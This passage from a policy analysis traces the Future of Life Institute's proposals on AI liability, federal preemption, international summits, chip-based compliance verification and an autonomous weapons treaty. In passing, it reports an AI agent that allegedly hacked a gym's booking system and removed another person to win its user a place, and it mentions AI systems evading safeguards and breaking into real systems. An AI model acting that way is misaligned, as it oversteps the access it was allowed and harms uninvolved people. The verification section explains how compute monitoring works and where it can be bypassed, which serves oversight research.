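The best argument for strict liability is that the evidence victims would need, the records of design and training, is inside the company. As the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) puts it, "Victims can't prove what they can't see". Strict liability also makes a company consider whether to release a model at all, not just whether it took the precautions a court would expect.

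The opposing view is that a company should pay only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls this a core dispute and describes a case in Australia, where a user asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The fault might lie with the model's maker, the company that built the agent, the user or the gym's poor security, and strict liability for the maker could hold the others too little responsible. FLI's catastrophe bill would not help the person who lost the place, because the harm is far too small.

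Some catastrophes would cost more than any single company could pay. A proposal in Lawfare would have all frontier AI companies share the damages that one of them cannot cover, as state insurance guaranty associations do when an insurer fails. FLI's bill spreads the cost only among developers who helped make the harmful model and does not require insurance.

*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) deals with smaller harms by treating a model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The victim would have to show a defect. A court would consider how well the developer had tested the model and whether a person could have stopped it in time. Developers would have to keep safety records for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

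This second bill covers more than its name suggests, since it applies to any model with broad abilities and the potential to cause a single death or severe psychological harm. It also makes deployers and distributors liable if they contributed directly to the harm. A hospital that is exempt from liability after a catastrophe could therefore have to pay after a smaller accident. FLI has argued since 2022 that such users often cannot repair the model, but this bill would make them share liability with its maker.

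The third July bill, the Safe AI for Kids Act, combines a licence with strict liability. A chatbot could not be released to the public until an evaluator certified it against the state's standards on dangers such as self-harm, grooming and financial exploitation. The state would assign the evaluator and pay it from a fund, so that a company could not choose a lenient evaluator. The Future of Life Institute would make companies liable for any injury to a user, even if they took all reasonable care and no safer design existed.

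Despite its title, the bill covers every chatbot open to the general public. It also requires a new evaluation after any substantive change to the model, its safety filters or its content policies. Companies change these often, and waiting for an evaluation could delay urgent safety fixes as well as new features. *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, from Sen. John Curtis's office, describes a milder federal bill with annual independent audits.

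### State laws and liability shields

FLI wrote the July bills for the states, so Congress could preempt them by passing a federal law that stops states from making their own rules. The Senate rejected such a ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in summer 2025. Congressional leaders tried and failed to pass one through the annual defence bill that November, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws.

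Kleinman called the March request a "handout to Big Tech", but he objected specifically to preemption "without meaningful guardrails". In May the Future of Life Institute praised a "groundbreaking" federal proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn, probably the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had presented that bill as a single national standard. The bill would impose broad duties of care and remove old liability protections, according to ITIF's *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026). The think tank opposes both measures because it expects them to chill innovation and free expression.

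FLI therefore seems willing to let states lose some power in exchange for strong federal rules. This fits its request in 2023 and 2024 for a central federal authority, but not its claim, published with Kleinman's statement, that only Big Tech likes preemption.

FLI's position on liability shields has changed less. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and in 2024 no court had decided whether it also protects the makers of chatbots. In 2023 and 2024, FLI asked Congress to clarify that it does not protect them, even when a user's prompt led to the harmful output. FLI's later Pro-Human AI Declaration, quoted in *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, also rejects legal personhood for AI and any use of AI as a "liability shield" by the people who deploy it. All three July bills therefore bar companies from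 arguing in court that the model acted on its own.

### From a pause to a ban, and a new president

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Fortune (2025) quoted Tegmark as saying that criticism of AI had "gone very mainstream".

Most of the ban was already in Tegmark's position in October 2023, when he wanted no licence for uncontrollable AI until the safeguards were certain to work. The ban is longer than the six-month pause but covers less, because the 2023 letter applied to anything more powerful than GPT-4, a level companies have long since passed. The main change is the condition about public support, because even a developer that passes a safety test cannot prove by testing that the public agrees.

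The ban is also narrower than the one proposed in Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would prohibit systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. In 2023 Tegmark put systems "similar to the brightest human minds" in a category he considered controllable and beneficial.

In the 2025 submission for the Action Plan, Van Beek, who had advised the Republican Senate leader John Thune for 20 years, presented loss of control over AI as a threat to the presidency. He asked for a council of religious representatives and for AI "free from ideological agendas", a phrase close to one in Trump's order on AI. Much of this is a matter of presentation, since the moratorium the submission proposed was at least as strict as anything FLI had asked of Democrats.

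Van Beek left out the release licence, the federal AI regulator and strict liability, the core of the 2024 paper. He also wanted whistleblowers to report "engineered social agendas" in AI systems, which would invite the government to judge a model's politics. FLI made the omitted demands again in 2026, so it had probably dropped them because the White House would not have accepted them.

### Requests and results

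The Action Plan, published in July 2025, adopted some of FLI's milder ideas but none of the bans it proposed. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's federal evaluations of national security risks from frontier models. The plan also promised location checks on advanced chips and research into AI's effect on jobs, both similar to requests by Van Beek. Other parts conflicted with FLI's requests for export controls on dangerous open models and tougher antitrust enforcement. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the plan supported open-source AI and called for a review of Federal Trade Commission actions.

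California came closest to FLI's approach with SB 1047, which FLI supported. The bill would have required safety plans and annual outside audits for the largest models, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the published safety plans but dropped the audits and the limit on release. Days after the signing, FLI celebrated "a landmark moment for the AI safety movement", although neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires approval before release.

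In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the draft would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and put it in charge of a new system of independent auditors. The draft would also stop states from requiring tests before release, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that this ban would last three years. The draft would move closer to the outside audits FLI wants, but it could take away states' power to demand more. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In September Congress still had no consensus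 on AI rules, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Days before the House draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. On 3 June the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a response from its president, who called the order "an important step in the right direction" but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". In 2024 FLI had wanted auditors with the power to forbid a release and ruled out self-governance for the riskiest systems.

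There is little sign that FLI caused any of this. It proposed mandatory certification in April 2023, a month before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the Senate, but Altman's testimony got far more attention from legislators. Tegmark was one of 23 experts at the forum he attended, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. Six months after that forum, four senators proposed federal oversight of frontier models' hardware, development and deployment, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jack Reed's office. Tegmark had asked for controls at the same three stages, but the senators limited theirs to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and the announcement does not connect their proposal to FLI.

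Similarly, FLI asked for an off-switch in March 2025, and in 2026 Rep. Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would let regulators limit or shut down a dangerous system. He cited the OpenAI hack as the reason for urgency. An article from his office lists four AI safety groups that support the bill, but FLI is not among them.

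## International limits and institutions: submissions to the UK, the UN and the AI summits

FLI has argued since 2023 that the most dangerous AI needs international limits as well as national laws. A licence in the United States would not bind a developer in China, and a European fine means little to a company that sells nothing in Europe. FLI also argues that harm crosses borders, since criminals can use a model from one country to attack hospitals in another, and that competition discourages countries from acting alone. A government that slows its own companies may fear that a rival will overtake them, so every country keeps going even if all of them would rather slow down.

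Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that restraint depends on each side having enough confidence that the other is holding back too. FLI wants shared limits, an international agency to oversee them and a way to check that countries comply.

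### Four principles for the UN

In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute responded to a UN consultation on the Global Digital Compact, a planned set of commitments on digital technology. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) proposed four principles. "Risk identification and mitigation" would have everyone who builds or uses AI look for harms and reduce them. "Technological partnership" would put cooperation ahead of profit and politics. "Shared benefit and prosperity" would spread the gains, for example through a Windfall Clause, in which a company promises in advance to share extreme profits. "Loyalty" would require an AI system to put its user's interests first.

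FLI also asked for a new UN advisory body, where every country could discuss any AI issue, and a new UN panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. If these bodies worked, the UN could later design an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

UN members adopted the Compact in September 2024 and agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These are close to what FLI wanted, but both deal only with non-military AI, and FLI wanted a forum that could also discuss weapons. The Compact contains no loyalty principle, windfall clause or inspection agency.

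The match on institutions is weak evidence of FLI's influence. FLI took the idea of an advisory body from the UN's own plans, as it acknowledged in its submission, and France and Canada had proposed an AI version of the climate panel in 2018. However, FLI had unusual access as the "civil society champion" for AI in the Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation.

The submission was also milder than FLI's later papers. In it, FLI described self-governance as a flexible alternative to regulation, but six months later it told the British government that voluntary guidelines could not manage AI's risks to society.

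### The Bletchley draft and the Bletchley Declaration

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Brakel, 2023) contained a complete draft declaration for the hosts, with three principles and five commitments. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration.

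| FLI's draft | What governments agreed at Bletchley | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A. Powerful AI poses potentially catastrophic risks through accidents, misuse or structural problems | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | Close |
| B. The public sector must lead and carefully regulate advanced AI | Favoured a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety | Weak |
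| C. Risks cross borders, so governance needs intensive global coordination | Called many risks "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through cooperation | Close |
| 1. Meet every six months | Looked forward to meeting again in 2024 | Partial |
| 2. Increase public funding for safety research | Supported an international research network, without promising money | Partial |
| 3. Adopt national strategies with seven measures, including mandatory independent audits, monitoring of computing power, limits on open-source models and new liability rules | Promised risk-based policies that could differ by country, with testing tools and public expertise, but none of these four measures | Weak |
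| 4. Set up a working group to design a global agency | Nothing | None |
| 5. Encourage companies to share information with Britain's model task force | Encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, without naming the task force | Partial |

Governments accepted most of FLI's description of the problem but almost none of the obligations it proposed. FLI probably had little influence even where the outcomes closely matched its recommendations. Before Brakel wrote his paper, the British government had announced that it wanted the summit to produce a shared understanding of the risks and a process for international cooperation, and the paper refers to those aims.

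Some of FLI's requests to the hosts were met outside the declaration. China attended the summit, as FLI had wanted. FLI also wanted companies to submit their safety plans in advance. The British technology secretary asked leading companies for their safety policies in September, the same month as FLI's paper, and the companies published them days before the summit. The dates are too close together to tell who had the idea first.

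Brakel's roadmap for the period after the summit was more ambitious than his draft declaration. A working group would design the agency in time for a second summit in May 2024, with Britain as its temporary secretariat. The agency would identify risks, promote agreement on standards such as limits on dangerous capabilities, and help governments enforce those standards. Brakel pointed to a design by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an International AI Organisation would certify countries' regulation instead of inspecting each company. Governments would then refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

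Each government would also create a national AI agency and ban the deployment of any system that failed its audit. Brakel suggested a global database of AI incidents and an international safety research laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The second summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, but governments had no agency blueprint to discuss. Instead, sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

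### Red lines in Paris

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2024) reached the French hosts in November 2024. FLI published the final version, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The recommendations barely changed between versions. The final one mainly added references to a new international scientific report and recently released Chinese models. Any influence these papers had on the summit must have come from the interim version.

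FLI mainly asked for red lines against five things: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks and deception. It presented the list as an emerging consensus among Chinese and Western experts, and the same five red lines appear in a statement that scientists from both sides had agreed on in Beijing in March 2024. FLI also wanted France to persuade leading companies to accept independent verification, and countries outside the EU to put the Seoul commitments into law.

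The governments in Paris agreed to none of this. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which noted the earlier voluntary commitments but set no red lines. The United States and Britain did not sign it. FLI had suggested Singapore as a future host, but India held the next summit.

FLI's recommendations matched the summit's outcome most closely on a less controversial subject, public-interest AI. FLI had urged France to go ahead with an independent foundation to fund small AI models for public purposes, and at the summit France and its partners launched Current AI, a public-interest foundation with an initial $400 million. But public-interest AI was already one of the summit's five official tracks, so the hosts had little need for FLI to suggest it.

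FLI makes modest claims about its role at the summits, and they concern access. It says it supported the organisers with information and recommendations, and that the British government selected it as a "key civil society participant" at Bletchley. In the same Paris papers, FLI claimed much more credit for its work in Brussels, attributing the AI Act's coverage of general-purpose AI "in large part" to itself and its partners.

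Calls for red lines continued after the Paris summit. More than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025.

### The 2026 call for control

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They wanted companies to adopt mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

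This is the closest governments have come to Brakel's 2023 roadmap, though they proposed only to explore an institution, while he wanted a finished design within months. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories left out licensing, liability and recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one.

Recent events explain the statement's timing better than FLI's papers do. The statement refers to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and does not mention FLI. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Norway's prime minister recruited his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, by text message. Carney had his own proposal for a "technology stability" body.

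FLI welcomed the call and proposed further measures. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wanted every country to require licences before development and before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) made the softer request that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. He warned governments not to give companies a liability shield in return for accepting inspectors. He also asked for investment in hardware verification, which could make a deal between China and the United States possible.

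### Checking compliance through chips

Hardware verification relies on the largest models needing an enormous number of chips to train. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in FLI's catastrophe bill, would take one Nvidia H100 chip roughly 8,000 years at a sustained rate of about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A company with 30,000 of these chips could finish in about three months, but it would need a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity, which are difficult to hide.

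In 2023 Brakel wanted governments to begin by mapping large data centres and the supply chains for their chips. Companies would then report large training runs and eventually need a licence before starting one.

This could work within one country, but rivals may not admit each other's inspectors or believe each other's reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* says states will hesitate to sign an agreement unless they can get reliable information on compliance without exposing their secrets. It presents verification mechanisms built into the hardware as a promising solution.

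Such a chip could hold a secret key in a tamper-resistant component. To check the chip's location, a trusted server would send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance. The chip could also count its operations and use the key to sign the total, without revealing the model or its data. An inspector would add up the signed totals and compare them with the training runs the country had declared. If a cluster exceeded the agreed limit, or some chips stopped reporting, the authority could refuse to renew a digital licence that the chips needed to keep running.

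In 2025, FLI had already asked the White House for location checks and renewable licences built into chips. But older chips lack these functions, and a country that makes its own chips could leave them out or add a way to bypass them.

A count of operations also cannot show what the operations were for. An AI system could improve its successor through thousands of small experiments, each well below any reporting threshold. Counting is therefore better suited to capping the size of training runs than to enforcing the limits on recursive self-improvement that FLI now wants. Checking compliance with those limits would probably require someone to look at what a company's AI systems were doing.

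Other researchers also see both promise and limits in verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report on the Oxford Martin School's website, outlines workable ways to verify some agreements and likely technical and political barriers to verifying others, especially detailed rules for AI in weapons. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

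### Enforcement and the power of an agency

Even good verification would not force a powerful country to join. At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. An agency without the United States could not inspect many of the leading companies. Aguirre proposes that countries bar companies from their markets if they fail basic safety requirements. That could work for the EU, whose technology chief promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A small country has much less leverage, and losing a market would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

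Another objection is that an agency able to decide who may train advanced AI, or to switch off chips, would hold dangerous power. Brakel's 2023 design limits this power by leaving enforcement mainly to national authorities. But if the agency could switch off chips remotely, it would need much stronger checks than he described.

FLI has also been inconsistent about who should make the decisions. In 2023 it told the UN that every country should have a seat. For the Paris summit, it suggested splitting future summits into two tracks. Countries with critical AI capabilities and their major companies would dominate the track on general-purpose AI. A small group would probably reach agreement faster, but most of the people at risk would have little say in the agreement.

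FLI now has a project to promote a global AI agreement. FLI argues that it and others should work towards a framework that prevents the benefits of AI from concentrating in a few places, which is a separate problem from who controls the agency. It also announced in its newsletter an AI Treaty Builder, an interactive tool for assembling the parts of a possible agreement.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

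FLI is one of many organisations campaigning for a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, with meaningful human control over their use. In September 2026 it sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN Human Rights Office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries then formally proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Midway through November's review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous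 weapons*. But the convention's members decide by consensus. Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* describes how Russia refused the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented this as progress, but in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark called it "an empty agreement" and urged states to take the issue to another assembly. A majority could negotiate a treaty there without Russian or American consent, although the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.
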